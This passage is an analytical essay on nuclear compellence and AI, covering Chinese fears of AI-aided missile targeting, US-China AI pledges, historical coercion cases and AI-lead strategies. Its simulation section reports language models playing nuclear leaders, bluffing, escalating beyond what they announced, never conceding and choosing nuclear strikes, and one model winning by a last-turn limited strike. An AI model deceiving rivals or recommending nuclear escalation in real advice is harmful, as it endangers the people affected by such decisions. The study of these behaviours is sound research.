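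Chinese strategists worried that their missiles were vulnerable well before the recent progress in AI. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, cites a scholar at China's National Defense University who wrote in 2018 that precise conventional weapons could threaten nuclear forces. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University now worries about a combination of AI-aided reconnaissance, precision strikes and missile defence.

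The Federation of American Scientists estimates that China has about 620 warheads. The United States and Russia each have about 1,800 deployed, out of stockpiles of 3,700 and 4,400, according to Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine*. Clubic also cites a Pentagon forecast that China will have about 1,000 warheads by 2030. China has built about 320 new silos in its northern deserts, and in July 2026 it tested a long-range missile from a submarine. Its Rocket Force, which controls most of the nuclear missiles, is studying how AI could help those missiles get past defences.

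AI adds little to the threat against China's silos, because satellites can already see them. The silos protect the arsenal by using up the attacker's weapons. Aiming two warheads at each silo would take 640, more than a third of those the United States has deployed. China's trucks and submarines protect the arsenal by being hard to find. To leave China with no more than ten warheads, an attacker would have to destroy more than 98 percent of an arsenal of 620, or 99 percent of an arsenal of 1,000. China could not fire all of its warheads at short notice, so these figures somewhat overstate how hard a disarming strike would be.

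The studies are better evidence of Chinese fears than of American abilities. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) points out that the review does not show that AI can already find China's missiles and includes no official statement from Beijing. Military researchers are also supposed to consider the worst case, and an alarming paper may help an institute get money. But Xi led a meeting on military uses of AI in July, so the subject has reached the top of the government.

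The fear could become dangerous even if it is exaggerated. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan writes that Chinese leaders might have to choose between launching on warning of an attack and risking the loss of their whole arsenal. Two Chinese military institutes warned in 2026 that AI could amplify false information on its way up the chain of command. A government that had decided to launch on warning would have very little time to discover that a warning was false.

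Unlike Moscow in 1969, Washington has not tied a demand to China's fear for its arsenal, so it gets no concession. The fear could even make China less willing to limit that arsenal, La Nouvelle Tribune reports. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security says the American lead in advanced chips adds to China's worry. If so, export controls meant to preserve that lead probably add to it too, even though Washington has not used them to demand anything of China's nuclear forces.

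### Asking without threatening

The two governments have also made requests of each other about AI without threatening a penalty for refusal. Without a threat, the right-hand side of the compliance inequality is zero, so a government agrees only if it expects to gain. This rules out most of what a coercer might want, but still allows some useful measures against accidents.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch (Shanahan, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, 2025). The two countries held no formal follow-up talks. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, he and Trump agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Bessent had discussed using such a channel for serious AI incidents. Neither side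 would have to give up a system to use the channel, and because both made the same promise, neither appeared to have given in.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, he said that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second promise would allow a general to approve an operation and then let an AI system pick every target, which the first would rule out. China's official news agency gave a vaguer account, in which Xi proposed working together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says that the leaders discussed superintelligence without going into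 what it means.

They did not address the use of AI that worries Chinese researchers most. That same day, Trump, Xi and Putin called for talks on reducing nuclear risks, but Al Bayan reports that the results they announced did not cover AI in nuclear arsenals. Diplomats had apparently spent weeks exploring a joint statement to limit AI in nuclear command. That claim comes from a South China Morning Post report relayed by the Bulgarian site Pogled.info, and no government has confirmed it.

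Governments give up very little by promising to keep humans in charge of launches, because none is known to want a machine to make that decision. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology points out that AI will still shape all the information leaders use to decide whether to fire. To limit AI's use in finding missiles, Washington would have to give up an advantage it is spending heavily to gain, and Beijing would have no obvious way to check that it had done so.

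## Simulated crises: threats made by language models and automated systems

Governments that promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches may still ask AI systems for advice in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how such systems handle threats by having three language models play the leaders of nuclear powers: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Their threats got a rival to ease off only about a quarter of the time. In an experiment reported in *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked British citizens and members of parliament how they would respond to a nuclear threat that a computer would carry out.

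### The rules of Payne's game

Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had more warheads and better technology, and the other had a much larger army. Payne based this balance loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Nine games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

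On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and chose what to announce (its signal) and what to do (its action). The two could differ, so a model could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, and each saw the other's choices only on the next turn.

The models chose their actions from a 30-step ladder that Payne adapted from the American strategist Herman Kahn. Eight steps were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to where they started. The other 21 ran from formal protests through conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. The side that chose the higher step gained territory, and it gained more when the gap was wider. A side that got far enough ahead won outright. Threatening the other side's cities earned little extra territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon.

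### Many threats and no concessions

Payne counted 285 conditional threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The rival de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them, or 27 percent. Rivals de-escalated after 25 percent of all nuclear-level actions, including alerts and tests. They de-escalated after 18 percent of limited nuclear strikes and actions higher on the escalation ladder by one of Payne's counts, and 14 percent by another.

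Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, but the 73 percent of threats that did not bring compliance also include cases where the rival carried on as before. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats and often failed to follow through, although Claude's 34 threats did hardly better, with 29 percent bringing compliance. The examples Payne quotes from these two models are mostly warnings against doing something, such as making "further territorial advances", so the count is probably better evidence about deterrence than about compellence. It would also be more informative with a baseline showing how often rivals eased off without being threatened.

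On the last turn of one game, Gemini threatened to launch everything at the population centres of its rival, GPT-5.2, unless GPT-5.2 immediately stopped all operations. This was clearly a compellent threat, but each side saw the other's signals only after moving, so GPT-5.2 received the demand too late to obey it.

No model took any of the eight concession steps in any of the 21 games, even when it was losing badly. The most accommodating choice any model made was to return to the starting positions, which happened 45 times, or about 7 percent of the time. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

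The rules of the game are a simpler explanation. If a model conceded while its rival held firm, the model lost ground and got nothing in return. The game also did not allow a side deal like Kennedy's over the missiles in Turkey. In some scenarios, the models were told that backing down would destroy the regime or make allies defect. When Claude acted in the middle of the escalation ladder, where nuclear threats begin, it went further than it had announced 70 percent of the time, so a rival that gave way had little reason to expect Claude to stop where it said it would.

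Payne describes nuclear escalation in the game as a form of compellence because it gained territory. But the rules gave territory to the side that escalated further, whether or not the other side agreed, which makes it closer to brute force. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had the stronger nuclear forces, 57 percent of the total, and lost every match against the other models. That fits the view that an arsenal gives little leverage to a side unwilling to run risks. The rules may also explain the result, since a cautious player would tend to lose with any arsenal in a game that rewards escalating further.

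The models' credibility does not explain the outcomes well either. When Claude played itself, each side found the other highly credible, and the game ended in seven turns. Payne takes this as a sign that credible threats can speed up a conflict. But when GPT-5.2 played itself, it also found its opponent highly credible, and that game lasted all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

### What the deadlines changed

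Deadlines reversed the ranking of the models. The table leaves out the games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 kept escalation low and slowly lost ground. When there was a deadline, it waited and then escalated sharply near the end, often against a rival that had come to expect restraint. In one game, the side holding more territory after 15 turns would win a whole mining concession. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

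Khrushchev could let his Berlin deadline lapse, but the rules fixed the deadline in Payne's game, and whichever side was behind when it came lost. The deadline therefore gave the side that was behind a reason to gamble more than it pressed a target to comply. A government that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent by a certain date would be in a similar position.

Luck alone probably does not explain the reversal. If GPT-5.2's six wins had been spread at random among its twelve games, all six would have been in the eight deadline games only about 3 percent of the time. But much of the change comes from six games against Claude, which won the three played without a deadline and lost the three played with one.

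The games with a deadline also used different stories from those without one, which were about alliances and rising powers. In some of the deadline games, the models were told that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction", or that they had to consider all options because defeat would destroy the regime. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. He mentions earlier rounds in which GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario when nothing enforced the deadline. This suggests that the deadline itself mattered, but he gives no figures for those rounds.

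### Accidents that only went up

Payne's most widely reported finding was that nuclear use occurred in 95 percent of the games. His count covers every action from a limited nuclear strike upwards on the escalation ladder. That includes threats against cities, which rank higher than a limited strike even though no weapons are fired.

Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one, while in the other two GPT-5.2 chose a lower step and a random accident raised it to the top. Any nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of being raised one to three steps by accident. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that accidents could escalate a crisis but never calm it, and that Payne included them in his figures for how the models behaved. Both objections are fair, and they weaken the claim that GPT-5.2 was willing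 to start an all-out war.

The accidents, which happened in 18 of the 21 games, are still a useful test of Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance." Models were told when their own action had been an accident and were invited to consider telling their rival, but none ever did. The rivals took the accidents for deliberate aggression. The shared risk seems mainly to have made the other side look more hostile, whereas Schelling expected it to give both sides a reason to back away.

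### Other tests and human players

The nearest thing to a replication is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues presented 76 crisis scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2, and asked them to recommend one of five responses, ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. They varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times.

The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of their answers, and nearly all of these were threats. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in only 1.9 percent of its answers, and it was also the most likely to advise against any escalation. Models that answer a single question, with no opponent and no territory to win, therefore look much less warlike than the players in Payne's game.

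All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. This inconsistency is a serious problem for Payne's results, because he spread 21 games over seven scenarios and could seldom run the same match twice. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

A model may also behave differently because it is playing a game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a similar contest for nine models in which only one side had nuclear weapons. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English. This makes it hard to regard those models as having a fixed level of resolve.

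No people played Payne's game, so it can't show whether human leaders would have done better. An earlier experiment gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 107 national-security experts and to language models. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. Jensen and colleagues write more cautiously that the models "can be" more aggressive and that their answers shift with the scenario. The experiment included no nuclear options, so it provides little evidence of how either group would handle a nuclear threat. Newer models have since replaced all three that played Payne's game.

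### A threat that a computer would carry out

A computer that launches by itself would remove the main reason to doubt a nuclear threat, which is that a leader would have to decide to carry it out. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system close to this, known as Dead Hand. If it detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and had lost contact with the leadership, it would pass the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker, who would make the final decision.

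Schwartz and Horowitz set their scenario in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect such an attack, and British and American intelligence have confirmed that the system is on.

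The researchers ran the experiment three times and toned down the wording after the first, in which respondents read that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Members of parliament read both versions in random order, while each citizen read only one.

| Respondents | Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO attacks | Support for attacking anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher if automated | Lower if automated; strong opposition rose from 10.9 to 20 percent |
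| About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | Higher if automated | Slightly lower, but not statistically significant |
| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | About 39 percent in both versions | About 9 points lower if automated |

The members of parliament became readier to back down when the threat was automated, but they did not find it any more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to the public. In an article for War on the Rocks, the two wrote that automated threats were more credible and made people readier to back down, but only the second finding held for the members of parliament. With 117 respondents, the nine-point difference is a net change of only about ten people.

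The citizens' answers are also odd given the inequality for compliance, which depends on the gap between *p* and *q*. In the first study, automation raised *p*, the chance of a nuclear attack if NATO crossed the line, by 12.3 points. But it also raised the perceived chance that Russia would fire by mistake even if NATO held back, which is part of *q*, by more than 13 points. The gap therefore did not grow, and complying should have looked no more attractive than before. People may have opposed an attack simply because the situation seemed more dangerous. If so, an automated threat could frighten a public without giving its government a better reason to comply.

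Another group of respondents read a vaguer nuclear threat and found it less credible and less effective than the explicit ones. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), an earlier version of the study, explains that the researchers expected this because explicit threats carry higher audience costs. The result suggests one reason Beijing could dismiss Moscow's early hints in 1969.

The experiment has limits as a guide to a real crisis. The respondents risked nothing by choosing to fight, and even at their most worried, 42 percent of the citizens in the first study supported crossing Putin's line. They also knew that the system was on, whereas a real government could not be sure that its rival had handed nuclear weapons to a computer. Russia might well be bluffing, because a working system would expose it to the danger of a false alarm. In 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile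 attack, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided not to pass the report on, which no one could do if the system were fully automatic.

The threat in the scenario is also mainly deterrent. Russia has already seized what it wants, as Pakistan did at Kargil, and is warning NATO not to take it back. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that the threat could be seen as either deterrent or compellent. They expect automation to help compellent threats too, but they did not test one.

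Automating a compellent threat would probably be harder than automating a deterrent one. Sensors can detect a missile launch, but a machine that enforced a demand would have to determine whether the rival had complied by the deadline. It might be able to do this for missiles at known sites, but could hardly do it for a secret AI project. The machine would come close to Schelling's ideal of a compellent action that stops automatically when the rival complies. But if it wrongly determined that a nuclear-armed rival had refused, it would start the war the threat was meant to avoid.

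## What the cases share and where they differ

The table sets out the main compellent demands in the nine cases.

| Case | Demand | What it touched | Survivable arsenal? | Deadline | Assurance or side deal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US to Soviet Union, 1945 | Broader governments in Romania and Bulgaria | Friendly regimes | No arsenal | None | Peace treaties | Refused |
| US to Soviet Union, 1946 | No Soviet bomb | Future arsenal | No arsenal | None | US bombs to go later | Refused |
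| Soviet Union to the West, 1958 and 1961 | Leave West Berlin | Territory | Yes | Six months each time | Promise to respect the city's way of life | Refused |
| US to Soviet Union, 1962 | Remove missiles from Cuba | Weapons abroad | In part | Next day, called a "request" | No invasion; secret removal of Jupiters | Met |
| Soviet Union to China, 1969 | Attend border talks | Diplomacy, under a threat to the arsenal | No | None | None | Met |
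| India to Pakistan, 1999 | Leave the Kargil heights | Newly seized land | Uncertain | None | American interest in Kashmir talks | Met after two months of fighting |
| India to Pakistan, 2001–02 | Hand over twenty men, stop infiltration | Policy | Uncertain | None | None | Promises, mostly unkept |
| US to North Korea, since 2017 | Disarm | Arsenal | Uncertain, now likelier | None | Vague guarantees | Refused |
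| Russia to the West, since 2022 | Stop arming Ukraine | Policy | Yes | None | None | Supplies slowed |
| US to Russia, 2025 | Make peace | Captured land | Yes | Fifty days, then ten | A summit | Refused |
| US to China, 2025 | Trade concessions, action on fentanyl | Trade | Probably | Dates for new tariffs | Tariff cuts | Partly met |
| China to US, 2025 | Lower tariffs | Trade | Yes | None | Renewed supplies | Largely met |
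| Simulated crises | Mostly to stop advancing | Territory | Not tested | In 12 of 21 games | None possible | Rival eased off after 27 percent of threats |

### Small demands, large demands and 1969

Coercers did best when they asked for something limited, could check whether they had got it, and gave something in return, as Kennedy did over Cuba. They did worst when they asked for an arsenal or a friendly regime. The size of the demand separates the successes from the failures better than the target's ability to strike back does. Stalin refused demands over Romania before he had a bomb, while Khrushchev complied over Cuba despite having nuclear weapons. Arsenals still matter because governments adjust their demands to them, as Kennedy did when he asked Khrushchev to remove the missiles in Cuba but not those on Soviet soil.

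Deadlines do little to explain which attempts at coercion succeeded. A one-day deadline worked over Cuba, a ten-day deadline achieved nothing with Putin, and China came to the border talks without a deadline.

India's demand for twenty named men was limited and easy to check, but India offered nothing in return and didn't get them. Pakistan got very little for leaving Kargil, though by then India was already retaking the heights by force. Calling a demand limited because the target met it risks circular reasoning. Biddle warns that a stake may look limited only to the coercer, as it did to the Americans in Vietnam. A safer test is to ask beforehand what the target would still have after complying. Khrushchev would still have had his forces at home, while Kim would have had no nuclear weapons.

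The 1969 case is hard to fit with the others because Moscow got its talks with China despite offering nothing, setting no date and denying its own threats. Downes and Glaser (2024) count two Soviet attempts that year in *Compelling with the Bomb*, a study of nuclear threats. In June, Soviet bombers practised on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear sites, and the attempt failed. In August, Soviet officials asked foreigners about a strike, and the attempt succeeded. The demand and the nuclear balance were the same both times, so neither explains the difference. The signal had changed, but Soviet troops had also just killed 38 Chinese soldiers, which may also have mattered. The case does fit the pattern in one respect, since China gave up little by attending talks. But it also shows that fear can sometimes take the place of a side deal, at least against a state whose arsenal might not survive an attack.

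Another threat from that October suggests that frightening a rival achieves little without a clear demand. President Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert for more than two weeks to get Moscow to press North Vietnam to settle the war. To hide the alert from the American public, he kept it so small that it looked like a bluff. He also never clearly tied it to Vietnam, so Soviet leaders had to guess what he wanted.

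### How often compellent threats work

A larger collection of threats can show whether these patterns extend beyond a few famous crises. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) covers 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded a material change from another and threatened military force. Sechser counted a threat as successful only if the target met the main substance of the demand without being forced to. By that standard, 87 threats succeeded, or 41.4 percent. The American threat to Iraq in 1990 counts as a failure because the coalition had to drive the Iraqis out of Kuwait.

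Robert Kennedy's message to Dobrynin qualifies for Sechser's dataset of compellent threats. A fait accompli such as Kargil doesn't, because the victim can comply by doing nothing. A tariff doesn't either, because it involves no threat of military force. Few of the threats in the dataset had an explicit deadline, although Schelling thought compellence needed one. Sechser suggests this is because leaders prefer to stay flexible.

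The simple comparisons in the data are surprising:

| Challenger | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Spent more on its military than the target | 36.2% |
| Did not | 59.6% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 18.2% |
| Had no such advantage | 45.8% |
| Displayed force or mobilised | 50.0% |
| Did not | 12.5% |
| Was a democracy | 40.0% |
| Was not | 42.1% |

The last two rows do not support the idea that democracies make more believable threats because their voters punish bluffing. The nuclear rows rest on only six successes in 33 attempts. Sechser thinks nuclear weapons could plausibly have mattered in just one of the six, the Soviet threat to France during the Suez crisis of 1956. Even that case is doubtful, because Downes and Glaser think France very probably stopped for other reasons, and Biddle credits American economic and diplomatic threats.

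Downes and Glaser looked only for demands backed by an explicit or implied threat to use nuclear weapons. They found ten since 1945, and three worked: the American threat to Japan after Hiroshima, the American threat over Cuba, and the second Soviet threat to China. Other scholars have found that nuclear-armed states tend to win crises against states without nuclear weapons. Downes and Glaser object that nuclear weapons played no part in most of those crises.

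### Why strong states fail

Sechser's (2010) explanation in *Goliath's Curse* is that a target worries about what the coercer will demand next. Like Downes, Sechser argues that strong coercers offer too little to make up for the damage to a target's reputation. They could fix this by asking for less or paying compensation. The fear of further demands differs slightly from the assurance dilemma, in which the target fears punishment even if it complies.

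Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* works out the reasoning in a model where refusal leads to war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the disputed thing is worth 100 and the coercer has a 60 percent chance of winning it in a war. A weak target would lose 20 by fighting, and a tough one only 5. The weak target's 40 percent chance of keeping the thing is worth 40, so it expects 40 − 20 = 20 from war and will give up as much as 80 to avoid it. The tough target expects 40 − 5 = 35 and will give up at most 65.

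The coercer can't tell which kind of target it faces. If it would lose 10 in a war, it does better to demand 80 as long as the chance of a tough target is below 50 percent. If it becomes strong enough to do either target twice as much harm and halves its own losses, it will risk the larger demand as long as that chance is below 67 percent. The stronger coercer demands more and accepts a higher risk of refusal, so its threats may fail more often.

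A weak target will concede less now if a second dispute may follow. If it gives in, the coercer learns that it is weak and will demand 80 again. If it fights, it can pass for tough, and the next demand will be 65. If the target values the second dispute at half the first, fighting now saves it 7.5 later, which is half the difference between those two demands. The most it will give up now therefore falls from 80 to 72.5. In the inequality for compliance, that 7.5 is part of *f*, the expected loss to later demands.

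Sechser's main example is Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted a naval base, islands and a new border to protect Leningrad, and his negotiators pointed at the map and asked whether the Finns would give up this island or that one. The Finns saw that he was testing how far he could push them, and refused. The Soviet Union invaded and eventually took more land than it had asked for, but perhaps 127,000 of its soldiers died. In *Putin is discovering that overwhelming military power can be a curse*, Sechser (2022) compares this with the invasion of Ukraine, which also followed unsuccessful Russian threats.

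The model assumes that the coercer always fights when the target refuses. Stalin did fight when Finland refused, but a target with a survivable arsenal has good reason to doubt that the coercer would. The emphasis on reputation is also disputed. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox* uses more than 124,000 archival documents to catalogue American presidents' compellent threats since 1970, and its results cast doubt on theories about both reputation and assurances.

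### The disputes that nobody counts

Strong states might also seem to fail more often because of selection effects. A weak target that expects to lose may give way before anyone threatens it. The dataset then leaves out these easy successes, and the remaining threats are against unusually stubborn targets.

Suppose a strong state wants something from 100 others. Sixty give way when it asks. It threatens the other forty, and ten comply. A weaker state also wants something from 100 others, but none give way when it asks. It threatens only the twenty it thinks it can beat, and twelve comply.

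| | Strong state | Weaker state |
|---|---|---|
| Got its way without a threat | 60 | 0 |
| Made a threat | 40 | 20 |
| Threat worked | 10 | 12 |
| Recorded success rate | 25% | 60% |
| Got its way in all | 70 of 100 | 12 of 100 |

The weaker state looks better at coercion even though it got far less. Nobody knows how much of the gap in Sechser's figures comes from cases like these, and he warns that his comparisons don't control for other factors.

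Downes and Glaser doubt that many states have made concessions in advance to avoid a nuclear threat. A target would expect such a threat only over something important, so the concession would be large and easy to see, and they know of no such case. The target could also wait for the threat and concede then. Their argument is fairly convincing for nuclear threats, but less so for trade or military pressure in general, where a government can quietly drop a plan that would annoy a powerful neighbour.

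Selection also affects crises that do reach the point of a threat. Each side usually knows roughly how strong the other is before the crisis starts, and states that still go ahead tend to be determined or well armed. Downes and Glaser therefore expect the nuclear balance to predict little by then, except when the target did not see the nuclear threat coming. Khrushchev was partly in that position in 1962, because he had expected to finish the missile sites before the Americans found them.

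### Is compellence really harder?

Sechser compares his 41 percent success rate for compellence with two studies of deterrence, which found success rates of 59 and 50 percent. Deterrence succeeded more often, as Schelling would have expected, but Sechser calls the comparison tentative, and there are good reasons not to rely on it.

The most successful deterrence prevents a challenge from ever starting, so it leaves no event to record. No dataset has an entry for each year in which the Soviet Union did not attack West Berlin. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, distinguishes this general deterrence from immediate deterrence, which tries to stop a challenger that has already made a move. The two studies count only immediate deterrence on behalf of another state, so they leave out every challenger that was too frightened to begin and every year in which nobody wanted to attack.

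States that do start a challenge are hard to deter. Fearon argues that a state that challenges a clearly committed defender has already taken that commitment into account and must want the prize badly. Threats made after a challenge has begun may therefore fail most often when they are most believable.

Even the success rate for immediate deterrence depends on how researchers classify the cases. The political scientists Paul Huth and Bruce Russett found 34 successes in 58 crises. Lebow and Stein (1990) reviewed the same cases and accepted only ten as real attempts at deterrence, with at most two successes, because they required stronger evidence that the challenger had meant to attack and the defender had meant to fight. Deterrence therefore succeeded 59 percent of the time by the first count and at most 20 percent by the second, compared with 41 percent for compellence.

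Partial results are also hard to score. Sechser's success rate counts partial compliance as failure, while *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* places compromise halfway between success and failure. A deal like the one at Busan would count as a failure under the first rule and as half a success under the second.

Schelling still gives the better reasons for thinking compellence is harder than deterrence. The coercer has to act first, and the target has to give something up in view of others. The success rates are consistent with this but can't measure how much harder compellence is.

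### What nine cases can establish

A few cases are enough to refute a sweeping claim. The Cuban missile crisis shows that a nuclear power can be compelled, and Stalin's refusals show that a monopoly on the most powerful weapon does not always bring obedience. Good records can also show how a particular threat worked, as Dobrynin's cable does by recording the side deal over US missiles in Turkey.

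The nine cases are not enough to estimate a success rate. Even if the ten nuclear threats that Downes and Glaser found were a random sample, three successes in ten would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The nine cases are not a random sample, because most are famous for having been dangerous, and demands that a rival met quickly seldom become famous. They are not independent either, since leaders drew lessons from earlier crises, including from the false account of Cuba.

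The cases also cannot show how much each feature mattered, because the features occurred together. Kennedy made a modest demand that he could check from the air, offered two concessions, including the side deal, and had overwhelming forces nearby. No case has all the other features without the side deal, and none has only the side deal. Classifying the outcomes also takes judgement. Downes and Glaser think both sides achieved some success over Cuba, and someone who sees the settlement as a trade could reasonably not count it as a successful threat.

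Older cases may also be a poor guide to newer ones. *Contra Schelling* argues that coercion by leading powers works less well now because states depend on one another in many overlapping ways. China's use of rare earths in 2025 fits that argument, whereas Stalin had nothing comparable to withhold from Truman.

None of the nine cases involved a state with a large and lasting technological lead demanding something vital from a rival whose arsenal was clearly survivable. Governments may have avoided such demands because they expected them to fail, or they may never have been far enough ahead to try.

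## What an AI leader could demand

Some people who expect a country to pull far ahead in AI have suggested what it should do with its lead. Their proposals rest on argument, because no state has yet held such a lead over a rival with a survivable arsenal. In most of the proposals, the rival stops competing or accepts limits, and the leader promises to leave it alone.

### Bringing a rival to terms

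Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente" of democracies in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). According to *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, the coalition would control the AI supply chain, build quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking machines away from authoritarian states. It would also offer those states some of the benefits of AI if they stopped competing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his hope that the democracies' lead could bring about an "eternal 1991". China's leaders could easily read that as a wish for their removal, since the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

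Amodei added to the plan in 2026. In January, he wrote that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", The Decoder reports. In June, he compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members of his coalition would share chips, defend each other and reject AI-powered repression, while keeping full authority over their own affairs. He hoped the whole world would eventually join and wanted the disadvantages of staying outside to be clear.

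Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024, quoted by Amadori and colleagues) that the United States should offer China and other adversaries a deal once it is clear that America will win decisively. The adversaries would accept a non-proliferation regime and safety rules. In return, Washington would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. He expects them to accept because they will know they can't win. He also wants to avoid a standoff in which they try to sabotage Western projects at the last moment.

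Both plans offer the rival something for complying, as Kennedy did over Cuba. Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference also addresses the fear of further demands, at least in principle. Amodei's plan is less reassuring for Beijing, because giving up AI-powered repression might mean dismantling some of the surveillance the Communist Party relies on. The physicist Max Tegmark calls the entente strategy fundamentally flawed and against American security interests, whatever one's ethics or politics.

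In September 2026, Amodei (2026) made a more modest proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. As the last of three steps, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to check that they complied. But Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the essay also urged Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on China's remote use of foreign data centres.

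The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding China back, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*. The editorial does not establish China's negotiating position, and the two governments were still planning to discuss the risks of frontier AI that month. But it shows how a request to slow down sounds to a rival when it comes with a plan to keep that rival behind.

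### Telling the leader to stop

A rival might also make demands of the AI leader. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that China would wait to accept American "dictates". They expect any state that tries to gain dominance through AI to face sabotage, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The rival could start with spying and move on to covert sabotage, such as bribing insiders or tampering with training data. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, bomb the data centre, or threaten something unrelated to AI.

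Hendrycks and colleagues call this deterrence, which is the right term if nobody has started the project. But AI companies are already training ever more capable models, so a rival that becomes alarmed will usually be telling the leader to stop work already under way. Such a demand is compellence, even if both governments call it deterrence.

The rival would then face the usual problems of a coercer. It would have to set a deadline before the project finished, but might not know when the project would finish. It would have to specify which project must stop, although a data centre that trains a dangerous model may look like one that runs a chatbot. Each side would also see itself as the defender, which would make both more willing to take risks.

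Sabotage that breaks the project is brute force and needs no cooperation from the leader. To coerce the leader, the rival has to make sure the leader knows who did the damage and how to prevent more, which gives up some of the advantage of covert sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which gives an attacker cover. But engineers who blame a failed run on a software bug will fix the bug and try again.

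The threat of sabotage may be better at getting the leader to accept inspections, which Hendrycks and colleagues also hope it will do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader would lose 40 from sabotage, and that it puts the chance of sabotage at 80 percent if it refuses a demand and 30 percent if it complies. Complying then reduces its expected loss by 20. That is too little to make it abandon a project worth 50, but enough to make it admit inspectors if it would lose 10 from inspection.

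The leader might try to escape the threat by building its data centres underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees would still be a threat. Hendrycks and colleagues seem right that a large AI project is hard to protect, but that doesn't make the standoff stable. A rival with poor information has to decide whether a project is dangerous enough to attack, and the leader has to respond without knowing whether a worse attack is coming.

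### Promising to leave a rival alone

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could persuade other countries that it would not "trample" them, meaning use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They want to keep a frightened rival from attacking first. An AI leader making demands would need to give its rival much the same assurance.

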